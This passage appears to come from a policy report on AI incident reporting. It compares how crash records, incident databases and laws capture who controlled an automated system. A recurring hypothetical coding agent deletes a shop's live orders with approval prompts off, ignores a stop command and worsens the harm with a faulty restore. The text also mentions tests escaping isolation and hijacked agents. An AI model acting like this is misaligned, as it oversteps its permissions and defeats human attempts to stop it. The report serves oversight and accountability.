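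Tesla withheld its robotaxi narratives until May 2026, so outsiders waited about ten months to learn that a remote operator had been driving in the fence crash of July 2025. Without the narrative of the barricade crash, a reader could reasonably have taken the "None" in the operator field to mean that no person was involved.

Uneven redaction also distorts comparisons between companies. Motorhead found no remote driving in Waymo's and Zoox's reports, but before May a search of Tesla's reports would have found none either, because their narratives were withheld.

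Consumer Reports argues that companies may have trade secrets to protect, but that details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA replies that federal law limits what it can release. It has also told companies that most of the crash information on the form is widely available from police and in other crash databases. That is true of the location and the weather, but police seldom know that a remote operator was steering.

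Agent reports will sometimes have a better reason for secrecy, since a full account may describe a security hole that nobody has fixed. A time limit would deal with most such cases. The database would publish the details once the company had fixed the hole, or after a set number of months. The control timeline should stay public, because an entry such as "agent acting, approval rules off, stop command failed" would help an attacker very little. If a company wants to hide its version numbers, the database could replace each one with a fixed code, much as NHTSA does for vehicles. Readers could then see, for example, that "code 17" had failed at six companies without knowing which version it was.

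### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists more than 120 of these reports. Most concerned crashes that Tesla should have reported within one or five days of learning about them. Tesla filed many in one batch and the others over time. It attributed the delays to a data collection fault that it said it had fixed.

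The FSD investigation includes a fatal crash from November 28, 2023, which Tesla reported almost seven months later, on June 27, 2024. The day after reporting it, Tesla began work on an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility. NHTSA doesn't establish that the report prompted the update, but the agency could hardly have asked Tesla about the crash before learning of it. Report 13781-7181 appears in the lists for both investigations.

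In October 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), with a response due by November 21. The questions suggest several ways a report can be delayed. NHTSA asked about faults in the cars' communication modules, interruptions in data flow, failures in the software that searches the data, and older data that Tesla had gone back to process. It also asked when Tesla first learned of each crash, because the reporting deadline runs from that date.

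In the form's "source" field, Tesla had entered categories such as "Other: Internal Data Process Review" and "Other: Employee Verbal Notification", and NHTSA had to ask what eight of them meant. Readers can't compare reports by source if each company invents its own categories, so whoever runs an agent database should offer a list of defined sources and regularly review the "other" entries.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, citing a news article in which Tesla blamed a drunk driver. Even if Tesla was right, a Level 2 system could have been steering while the driver was drunk, and an allegation that the system was engaged is enough to require a report. If a company decides what caused a crash before deciding whether to report it, it will leave out the cases where the cause is in dispute.

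Delays can produce false trends as well. Suppose a fleet has 20 crashes every month from January to July, but a data fault holds up half the reports from the first six months until July. A chart by filing date will show 10 crashes a month through June and then 80 in July. If the company released new software at the start of July, it will look much more dangerous than the old version. A chart by crash date avoids the spike, but in June it would have shown only half the true number. An agent database should store the dates of the harmful action, the harm, the company's discovery and the report, and mark recent months as incomplete.

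An absence of reports can be just as hard to interpret. In January 2025 NHTSA noted that Tesla had not reported any crashes involving Smart Summon or Actually Smart Summon, features that let an owner use a phone to call a car across a car park. According to Fortune (2025), this alleged failure to report was part of the reason NHTSA opened an investigation. Tesla may have reported none because the order covers only publicly accessible roads, while people mostly use these features in parking areas. NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026) reported that NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2026, after Tesla had released six software updates. Although the agency eventually judged the risk to be low, a researcher would have been wrong to treat the absence of reports as evidence of safety.

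### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first report to NHTSA described the impact but left out the dragging, though its employees already knew about it.

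The control fields could all have been correct. The automated system was engaged, nobody was at the wheel, and another driver had caused the first collision. A reader would probably have concluded that the automated car had little chance to avoid the harm. But the dragging resulted from a separate decision by the system after the impact. Because the report left out the dragging, it gave no reason to examine how Cruise's cars behaved after a collision, the defect Cruise later recalled its fleet to fix.

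California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. In an agreement with the Department of Justice, it also admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. It paid another $112,500 to settle with a California regulator. The NHTSA penalty was about 1% of the current maximum for a related series of violations. Losing the permits probably hurt Cruise more, because it ended the driverless service.

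An agent can do similar damage after its first mistake. Suppose the online shop's agent had detected that it was deleting live orders and tried to repair the database from an old backup, which erased that morning's new orders. A report that covered only the deletion would record the right controller and setting but miss the second harm. An incident form should therefore include a field for what the agent did between the first harm and when it stopped, and give each harm its own marks on the control timeline.

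### Add-on systems and comma.ai

The order works best when one company makes both the car and its automation. The US company comma.ai instead sells a windscreen-mounted device that connects to a car the customer already owns. The device runs openpilot, driver assistance software whose code anyone can copy and change. TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma's self-driving kit after a string of crashes* reports that it works with more than 350 models from 27 carmakers.

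On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into five crashes in which cars with these devices hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles, killing three people and injuring 11 others. NHTSA learned of the crashes through crash reports under the order, a consumer complaint and contact with police (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Lambert found four of the five reports in NHTSA's public data, including one of the two fatal crashes, so the other fatal crash is apparently missing.

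In the fatal crash in the public data, a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped emergency vehicle in Louisiana in February 2026. In its report, comma.ai pointed to third-party software that seemed to be running on the device. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026) identifies the software as FrogPilot, a modified version of openpilot. It also cites a police account that seems to describe the same crash. In that account, a RAV4 hit an empty police car that had its warning lights on, and two passengers in the RAV4's back seat died.

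Several parties could have known part of what happened in such a crash, but the order treats them differently:

| Party | What it might know | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and police | That a crash happened and a device was in the car | None |
| Carmaker | That an air bag opened, if the car sends data | If NHTSA has named it and it has notice that automation was engaged |
| Device maker | Whether the device was on and what software it ran | If NHTSA has named it and it has notice |
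| Author of the modified software | How the changes affected the driving | Only if NHTSA has named the author |

A crash could go unreported if the carmaker does not know about the add-on and the device maker does not know that the air bag opened, because it takes both facts to make the crash reportable. The person who made the changes might be a volunteer whom NHTSA has never contacted. Crashes involving one product may also be recorded under many makes of car, so an analyst looking for patterns by carmaker could miss the device they had in common.

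Even a prompt report may leave control unclear. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) describes the system as "powered on or engaged" in the five crashes, which could mean that it was steering or only switched on. 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) explains that openpilot controls both steering and speed in some models. In others it only keeps the car in its lane, while the carmaker's cruise control handles speed and braking. If a car of the second type failed to brake for a stopped vehicle, openpilot would not have been in control of the braking. A record would show this only if it had a controller entry for each function.

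A user can install an open-source coding agent, connect it to one company's model, add a tool written by a stranger and change the approval rules. If the agent then deleted data, the model developer would see the requests but perhaps not the deletion, and the tool's author would see nothing. If only large developers had to report incidents, a report would depend on the victim contacting the right one. The form should list both the product as released and the software that was actually running, including any modifications. Whichever company first learns of the harm should have to report it, and should have a simple way to pass the report on to the others.

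### Liability and confidential reporting

If a company writes a detailed report, its opponents in a lawsuit may use it as evidence. NHTSA reduces this risk by not asking on its form who was at fault, but the narrative can still hurt the company, so the safest narrative is short, accurate and uninformative. Penalties discourage false reports and missed deadlines, but they do little to make companies volunteer details.

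Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to report mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding the reports to a public database. NASA cannot punish anyone, so people have less reason to fear reporting to it than to the FAA.

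The FAA generally won't use these reports to take action against the people who wrote them, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it will still waive the penalty, though it can put the violation on record, provided that the person reported within 10 days, the violation was not deliberate, and the person has had no other violation in the past five years. The protection doesn't prevent an airline from disciplining its pilot or an injured passenger from suing.

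Once NASA has removed the identifying details to keep a report confidential, an investigator can't ask the pilot another question. The number of reports can't measure how often something happens, because people choose whether to report.

| Design | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports, mostly public, as under NHTSA's order | Outsiders can check companies and regulators | Companies write with lawsuits in mind |
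| Mandatory reports that only a regulator sees | Companies can include sensitive logs | Nobody else can check the regulator's conclusions |
| Voluntary confidential reports, as with ASRS | People describe their own mistakes and near misses | No reliable counts and little follow-up |
| Independent investigation, as by the NTSB | Investigators can examine evidence from every side | Only a few cases, with results a year or more later |

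Federal law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the probable cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, although the parties can use much of the underlying factual evidence. An AI incident system could similarly let courts use the control timeline but not a company's own analysis of what it should have done differently. This would encourage companies to look for their mistakes, and victims could still learn who or what was acting.

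For agents, reports of serious harm should probably be mandatory, with a confidential channel for everything else. The confidential channel would be most useful for facts that no log contains, such as a whole team approving prompts without reading them. But copying ASRS would not be enough to get people to use the channel. Pilots report partly to protect a licence that the FAA could suspend, and the engineer who turned off the shop's approval prompts has no such licence. The engineer is more likely to fear the employer, so the law would have to stop employers from dismissing people for reporting.

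## What public AI incident databases record about control

Public AI incident databases record much less about control than NHTSA's crash file, which has gaps but includes coded entries for the system engaged and the type of operator. Useful points of comparison are whether each database names the controller, gives the autonomy setting in force and lists the handoffs. Several have some kind of autonomy field and one records who acted, but none appears to have a field for handoffs.

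### The AI Incident Database

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists the fields of a basic record in the AI Incident Database (AIID) as an incident number, a title, a description, a date, and the alleged deployer, developer and harmed parties. If the online shop's deleted orders were in the database, the record would name the shop and the agent's vendor. The engineer, the permission mode and the failed stop command would appear only if somebody mentioned them in the description.

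Outside groups add detail to incidents in the AI Incident Database by filling in extra sets of fields, called taxonomies. The database's *List of taxonomies* includes three.

One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Its older version is still online, with counts for each value of its autonomy field. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives these:

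| Level of autonomy | Definition | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| High | No human takes part in carrying out the action | 31 |
| Medium | The system decides and a human oversees the resulting action | 36 |
| Low | The system offers support, and a human decides and acts | 14 |
| Unclear or unknown | | 10 |

The autonomy field has an entry for 91 of about 100 incidents, and only 10 of those are "unclear". Yet the same coders could not tell in 44 cases whether harm had happened or only nearly happened. Press reports are unlikely to be clearer about human oversight than about harm, so the coders probably judged autonomy largely from the kind of system involved, for example by treating any recommendation engine as highly autonomous. Entries made this way are closer to the most autonomy a system was designed to have than to the autonomy it had during the incident.

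The older version also has a field for up to three parties responsible for the system, meaning those that "had operational control" over it or over the people who did. This is close to a field for the controller, but it combines control with responsibility, and the most common entries are companies. Tesla appears five times, and the field doesn't show whether the company's software, a driver or an employee was acting.

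CSET's newer version has a better question. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, coders have to judge how autonomously the technology operated "at the time of the incident". However, the explanation under the question defines autonomy as an AI's capability to operate independently, which is different from how independently it operated during the incident. The three levels run in the opposite direction to SAE's, with Level 1 the most autonomous. At Level 1 the system acts with no simultaneous human oversight. At Level 2 it acts while a human oversees it, and at Level 3 it makes suggestions that a human chooses whether to follow.

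The definition of Level 2 also varies within AIID's website. On the charts page, Level 2 means that a human "actively observes" the system and can override it. The *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, which sets out the coding definitions, requires only that a human can observe and override it. This difference affects how the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 is classified, because the driver could have overridden Autopilot at any moment but had hardly touched the wheel. The crash is clearly Level 2 under the looser definition but arguably Level 1 under the stricter one, which is close to how Wang and colleagues coded it.

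Four more fields record whether the incident happened during a test, who ran the test, and whether conditions were controlled or operational. They could be useful for cases like Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, which were supposed to be isolated but reached the open internet. But under the instructions for both "operational conditions" fields, coders should enter "yes" for a test in controlled conditions. This looks like a copying error, and a coder who followed it literally would reverse the answer.

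Another field records whether the AI was interacting with another AI. The instructions describe this as very rare and give the examples of two chatbots talking and two automated vehicles crashing. Agents that pass work to sub-agents now interact with other AIs routinely, and a "yes" in this field would not show which AI had control.

Only a minority of incidents in the database have these fields filled in. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reports 214 incidents with CSET codes when the database held more than 750. According to the notes to its taxonomy, CSET stopped coding in June 2024, having coded nearly 300 incidents. Two years later the database held 1,505 incidents, so at most a fifth had CSET codes. Coding ended before agents with permission modes were in wide use, so the autonomy field is missing for most of the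 incidents where it would now matter.

The second taxonomy, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), has no field for autonomy, controllers or handoffs, but it has a good way of handling doubt. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, a coder marks each label as "known" if it almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. The coder can also attach the passage from the report that supports the label and a comment on the reasoning.

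GMF codes existed for 188 incidents when Paeth and colleagues wrote. The counts suggest that press reports usually make clear what a system was for but often leave open how it worked. Coders recorded autonomous driving as the known goal of 37 systems, and they seldom recorded a goal as only potential. They were much less sure about technology, marking convolutional neural networks, a common method for analysing images, as known in 47 incidents and potential in 39. Press reports probably often leave a system's autonomy setting unclear too. A coder could still enter "prompts turned off: potential" and quote the sentence that suggested it, which would be more informative than recording only an autonomy level.

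The third taxonomy comes from the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its "Entity" field has three values and records what the coder takes to be the main cause of the risk. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 699 incidents under "AI", 281 under "Human" and 8 under "Other". These counts don't show that AI was in control in 71% of incidents, because the field records cause rather than control. "Human" covers choosing poor training data, which may have happened years before an automated system did the harm with nobody present. In the shop's case, one coder might enter "AI" because the agent selected the deletions, and another "Human" because the engineer had turned off the prompts.

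MIT's taxonomy, which records cause instead of control, covers far more incidents than the other two because a language model classifies them. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that sends each incident's reports to a Claude model for a summary and classification. It then sends a second request to rate the severity of the harm. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the resulting tracker classifies 1,600 incidents from AIID.

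### The OECD's criteria and monitor

The OECD published a common format for incident reports in March 2025. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) explain how they reduced 88 candidate criteria to 29. Seven are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's relation to the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

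The candidates included an "action autonomy level". In the final list this became criterion 26, "Maximum autonomy level of AI system(s)". It is optional, and the reporter can choose only one value:

| Value | OECD's gloss | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| No-action autonomy | Human support | The system informs and people act |
| Low-action autonomy | Human-in-the-loop | A person agrees before the system acts |
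| Medium-action autonomy | Human-on-the-loop | A person watches and can step in |
| High-action autonomy | Human-out-of-the-loop | The system acts without a person |
| Other | Specify | |

The main problem is the word "maximum", which the framework does not define, so two reporters could answer in different senses. If it means the most the product can do, nearly every coding agent on the market gets "high", including one whose user approved each command. If it means the most the system did during the incident, the entry is closer to a record of the setting in force, but it still omits when the setting changed and who changed it.

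The OECD form's mandatory criterion on how the system relates to the incident is mostly about cause. Reporters can select several values, among them "direct cause", "contributing factor", "failure to act" and "human error". In one of the OECD's examples of human error, an automated vehicle detects a likely collision and starts to change lanes, but the driver, unaware of the danger, prevents it. A control timeline would show the system acting and then the driver taking over. The required entry on the form is "human error", and only the free-text description could show that control had passed from the system to the driver.

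Other optional criteria would help to identify the parties. One covers the system's name and version, and another covers interaction between several AI systems. A third covers the organisations that "developed and/or deployed" the system, but it has a single text box, so it may be unclear which role a named organisation had. Reporters must also state their own relation to the incident, for example as a user or as an employee of the developer. This helps readers judge an account of who was in control, since different reporters have different interests in the answer.

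The way the OECD chose its criteria may explain why there is no handoff field. It drew all 88 candidates from four sources: its own AI classification system, its AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), AIID, and a product recall portal. Ten criteria qualified because at least three of the sources had them, and the other 19 filled gaps. This is a sensible way to make databases compatible, but it can't produce a field that none of the four sources had.

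AIM collects incidents from news media. Its 27 criteria include the type of harm, severity, industry, country and affected groups, but the OECD's summary of them doesn't mention autonomy. Perset and colleagues planned to open AIM to submissions and to tag its news items with the 29 criteria. Even if every item gets those tags, the autonomy tag will show a maximum level.

### AIAAIC and the Agent Incident Registry

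The AIAAIC Repository has more fields than AIID's basic record. The fields Agarwal and Nene list include the system's name, technology and purpose, the sector, country, deployer and developer, and the media coverage that brought the case to light. None records a controller, a setting or a handoff. The repository has grown by more than half since September 2024, when it held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues, but the new cases add no structured information about control.

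AIAAIC also includes events in which no AI system was acting. Agarwal and Nene object to one entry, about smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because they don't consider it an AI incident. Whether it belongs depends on the repository's purpose. If AIAAIC added a field for who or what was in control, it would need a "not applicable" code for such events.

Among public databases, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, which covers only events involving AI agents, comes closest to what an investigator needs. The company, which sells AI security products, codes every record for who acted, how, what the agent could reach, whether a safeguard worked, and whether real harm followed. Users can filter the records by autonomy. The registry also separates agents that acted on their own from agents that someone made to act, which roughly distinguishes ordinary agent failures from hijackings.

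Its rules on evidence are strict for a public database. Each record needs a source that Enkrypt AI has retrieved and a sentence quoted from it word for word. Records with only second-hand evidence are marked "medium confidence", and leads that nobody can verify stay in quarantine. The registry includes researchers' demonstrations but never counts them as harm. These rules make it harder to invent an incident, though a quotation that proves an agent deleted files may not show what mode the agent was in. A filter by autonomy also gives only one value per incident, so it would not show that the shop's engineer had changed the setting at 10:08. The registry comes closest to recording a handoff when it records whether a safeguard held. That would presumably include a stop button that failed, but it would miss a user who handed over control without noticing.

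### Proposed templates

Three groups have proposed templates that a regulator or database could adopt. CSET's *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) lists components for mandatory reports, summarised as the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the affected parties, and the context and circumstances. The list is deliberately high-level. The autonomy setting could go under technical data and the handoffs under circumstances, but the main headings mention neither, so a reporter could omit both.

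According to Sidhu and colleagues, the technical data would include system cards and model cards, documents in which developers describe a model's abilities, limits and tests. These help establish what an agent could do, but not what a particular customer had switched on at the time of the incident. CSET also recommends that an independent agency look for facts that nobody could discern when the report was filed. That may be more useful here, because the facts of a disputed handoff will often be unclear at that stage.

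Agarwal and Nene compared AIID with AIAAIC and designed a schema of 30 fields to replace both. Six of the fields were in neither database: the application's version, the severity, the causes, and three types of harm. The version field is an improvement, but eight of the 30 fields describe types of harm and none describes control. In the accompanying list of causes for critical infrastructure, "human-related AI errors" covers both design flaws and oversight errors, so a developer's mistake and a supervisor's lapse would get the same code.

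The template by Sidhu and colleagues has an optional text box called "Deployment configuration" that prompts the reporter to describe the system's level of autonomy and its connections to outside tools. Another optional box is for how people were actually using the system. A reporter could describe the shop's permission mode very well in these boxes, or write only "autonomous agent".

Some of the template's other features would suit a control record. Reporters fill in a separate block for each system that may have contributed, so a parent agent and its sub-agent can have separate entries. They must describe the incident by its observable behaviour and avoid causal explanations. Reports can also be initial, follow-up or final, so a company can correct its account when it finds the logs. The form has no specific place for configuration settings and change records, although the same paper's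 monitoring guidelines would have companies keep them.

The table below summarises all of these. "Coverage" means the number of incidents with the relevant codes, where there is a figure.

| Database or template | Controller | Autonomy setting in force | Handoffs | Status and coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID, basic record | No; alleged deployer and developer | No | No | 1,505 incidents in June 2026 |
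| AIID, CSET taxonomy | No; the older version has responsible parties | Partly; three levels | No | Nearly 300 incidents; ended June 2024 |
| AIID, GMF taxonomy | No | No | No | 188 incidents |
| AIID, MIT taxonomy | No; main cause of the risk | No | No | 988 incidents on AIID's page |
| OECD criteria | No; relation to the incident is mandatory | No; "maximum" level, optional | No | A format for others to use |
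| OECD monitor (AIM) | No | No | No | Collected from news media |
| AIAAIC | No; deployer and developer | No | No | 2,249 records in June 2026 |
| Agent Incident Registry | Partly; who acted | Partly; a filter by autonomy | No; whether a safeguard held | Every record coded for who acted |
| CSET's 2025 components | Not a main component | Not a main component | Not a main component | Proposal |
| Agarwal and Nene | No; deployer and developer | No | No | Proposal |
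| Sidhu and colleagues | No; systems involved | Optional free text | No | Proposal |

A handoff could still appear in the free text of any of them.

### What press reports leave out

Better fields would solve only part of the problem, because a database can record only the incidents that reach it. Members of the public submit reports to AIID, mainly from news articles, legal allegations and other public disclosures, and editors review them. Paeth and colleagues thank 96 named submitters for supplying more than 3,300 reports from 1,200 websites, so coverage depends a good deal on what a fairly small group of people notice. AIM searches outlets rated as reputable based on their web traffic. A deletion at a small shop would probably never appear in either database.

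Journalists write about what happened and who was harmed. They seldom know which permission mode was on, and most of their readers wouldn't be interested. CSET anticipates this kind of gap in its coding instructions. It warns coders that they will probably not have enough information about the methods behind an AI system and should enter "unclear".

Paeth and colleagues, who edit AIID, distinguish facts that are unavailable to a database from facts that nobody can obtain. This is close to the difference between "withheld" and "not recorded". A law that forced companies to report would help only with the withheld facts. Editors who work from press reports often can't tell which code applies and would have to enter "unknown".

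Press coverage also combines events that had different controllers. One AIID entry concerns NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. Some drivers may have taken control a second before impact and others not at all, but the entry could hold only one autonomy level for all the accidents. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, Paeth and colleagues can't establish when the discriminatory algorithm entered the process. Without that date, no one can tell which accusations officials made alone and which followed the algorithm's advice.

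AIID's editors have proposed a lighter way to handle repeated events, by listing them as "variants" of a known incident if they share its causes and systems and result in a similar harm. For agents, the autonomy setting would be a useful addition to that test, because two deletions by the same agent are not good variants of each other if a person approved one and nobody saw the other.

The selection of stories can distort the control fields even when every entry is correct. Suppose agents cause 1,000 harmful deletions in a year, half with a person approving each action and half without. An agent that "went rogue" makes a better story, so the press covers 10% of the unapproved deletions and 2% of the approved ones:

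| | Approved by a person | Not approved | Share not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions that happened | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Deletions in the press | 10 | 50 | 83% |

A researcher who coded every report correctly would conclude that five in six deletions happened without approval. The bias might also run the other way, because a company that can blame a careless user has more reason to talk to a reporter than one whose product ignored a stop command. Nobody has measured either effect for agents.

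### Whether coders agree

An autonomy code is useful only if different people would choose the same code for the same incident. CSET had two people code every incident independently, then used peer review and random quality checks. Paeth and colleagues report that clearer definitions and examples reduced but did not eliminate differences between coders, partly because coders bring different cultural and personal experience. They do not report a rate of agreement for autonomy or any other single field.

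Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people would sometimes agree by luck:

*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters when one value is very common. Suppose two coders each put 70% of incidents at the highest autonomy level, 20% at the middle and 10% at the lowest. They would agree by chance on 54% of incidents (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is only 0.57.

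The best available figures on agreement are for an easier task than judging who or what was in control. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tested whether people and a language model agreed that an incident belonged to a given topic.

| Topic | Average kappa between two people | Average kappa between the model and a person |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries involving automated vehicles | 0.56 | 0.69 |
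| AI chatbots | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was small even for its time, so models can probably do this kind of sorting about as well as people. But each topic had at most six pairs of human raters, and the paper presents the result as a sanity check. It also sets aside one case of perfect agreement between the model and a person, because the person may have seen the labels. The human raters agreed only moderately on whether an incident was about injuries from automated vehicles, so people may well do worse at judging how closely a driver was supervising.

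In Mylius's spot checks of the MIT coding, roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Disagreement was more common for harms that depend on wording than for ones that can be counted, and an autonomy level depends heavily on wording. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared model ratings with expert consensus on 10 incidents. Ten incidents are enough to find confusing definitions but not to estimate the rate of agreement. If a model matched the experts on 8 of 10, its true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%.

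None of these studies measured agreement on autonomy, controllers or handoffs, and there seems to be no published figure for any of them, whether between people or between people and models. A first estimate for autonomy would take fairly little work, because AIID keeps the codes of CSET's individual annotators as separate sets and anyone can download its data.

High agreement between coders would not prove that their codes were right. If both coders assume that any coding agent runs without supervision, they will agree but be wrong about every incident in which the user had approvals turned on. A good study would therefore include some incidents with public logs, and compare the logs with the coders' answers based only on press reports.

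### Why editors keep fields few

Database editors have good reasons not to add fields. The OECD wants a format that anyone can use, including a member of the public who saw only the harm. Perset and colleagues argue that keeping most criteria optional makes reporting simpler while leaving room for detail. Sidhu and colleagues would limit first reports to what a reporter can reasonably provide and leave technical detail for later. A long form may also produce worse data if people guess to finish it.

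AIID's history supports the case for short forms. The OECD counted 70 criteria in CSET's taxonomy and 18 in GMF. People applied each of these taxonomies to fewer than 300 incidents, while a model applied MIT's much shorter one to nearly 1,000, according to AIID's page. AIID's editors keep taxonomies separate from the basic record because they expect reasonable people to classify the same incident differently.

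These arguments are about how many fields to have and don't settle which ones. The OECD requires every reporter to choose how the AI system relates to the incident, from options that include "direct cause" and "human error". It is usually easier to establish who was acting than what caused the harm. The OECD still needs some link between the AI and the harm to tell an AI incident from any other event. Stating whether an AI system was acting, advising or absent would often provide that link, and would also identify who or what was in control.

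The OECD could replace "maximum autonomy level" with "approval rules in force when the harmful action began" without taking up more space on the form, and accept "unknown" as an answer. A handoff field could start by recording whether anyone tried to take or give up control during the incident, with three options: success, failure and no attempt. This would miss most of what belongs in a control timeline, but researchers could at least use it to find the cases worth reading.

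A language model could fill in 70 fields for every incident in AIID in a day or so, whereas CSET's staff took two years to do a fifth of them. But the model would be working from the same news articles, so for most past incidents the accurate entry under "approval rules in force" would be "unknown". A model that had to choose a level would probably infer it from the type of product, as the early human coders seem to have done.

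## What reporting laws ask about control

Through a reporting law, a government can question the company that holds the logs, which editors working from news articles cannot do. So far, legislators have used this power to ask very little about control. The main duties that apply specifically to AI incidents are:

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
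| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
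| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

New York first planned its own definition of a safety incident, which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the amended act uses California's definition instead. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the 72-hour reporting deadline and mentions a similar Illinois law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), so it creates no legal duty to report.

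### The EU's serious incidents

Both EU duties apply to serious incidents, which are those that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider has two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for most other cases.

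Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use for hiring or banks use for credit decisions. The EU originally set it to start in August 2026, then delayed most of the high-risk rules. The amending regulation of July 8, 2026, on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, moves the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. The new timetable doesn't include Article 73, so the reporting duty may formally apply already, but it probably doesn't bind anyone until the definition takes effect. The law firm Pinsent Masons also lists incident reporting among the delayed rules.

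A provider must report once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, an indirect link is enough, even if a human decision came between the system and the harm. For example, if a doctor relies on an AI system's wrong reading of a scan and gives a patient the wrong treatment, the provider can't avoid reporting by arguing that the doctor was in control.

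The draft form for these reports is the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). It has boxes for a serial number, a lot number and a "manufacturer awareness date", which suggests that the drafters adapted a form for physical products. Its only coded question about control is "Operator of system at the time of the incident", which can be answered "professional user" or "other". The form has no questions about the system's autonomy, human oversight or attempts to stop the system.

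If the online shop's coding agent counted as high-risk, its vendor would probably tick "professional user" for the engineer, who was in a meeting when the agent deleted the orders. A careful reporter could write "AI agent" under "other", but most people would take "operator" to mean a person. The reporter could give the sequence of events only in a free-text box, which must also cover what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause.

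Submitting the form does not imply that the system failed or contributed to the incident, so a company can report first and dispute the cause later, as it can under the US crash order.

The second EU duty is already in force and covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission published a separate form for these models in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* explains that the form's fields follow Commitment 9 of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

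The Code comes closest to requiring a control timeline. Companies that sign it agree to report the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident, and how the model was involved. They also agree to provide a root cause analysis that covers the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. For the shop, a good report would include the approval at 10:08, the second credential and the failed stop command. However, the Code does not require the company to name the controller at each step or give the approval rules in force. A model developer may not know those rules if another company made the agent software.

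Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this duty applied to the break-in at Hugging Face, and note that OpenAI informed the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. They warn that the duty may not cover future incidents. For example, it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, because it applies to models on the EU market.

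According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents they had recently had, where those incidents had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The first two are simple facts that a standard form could collect for every incident.

### California's short form

California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

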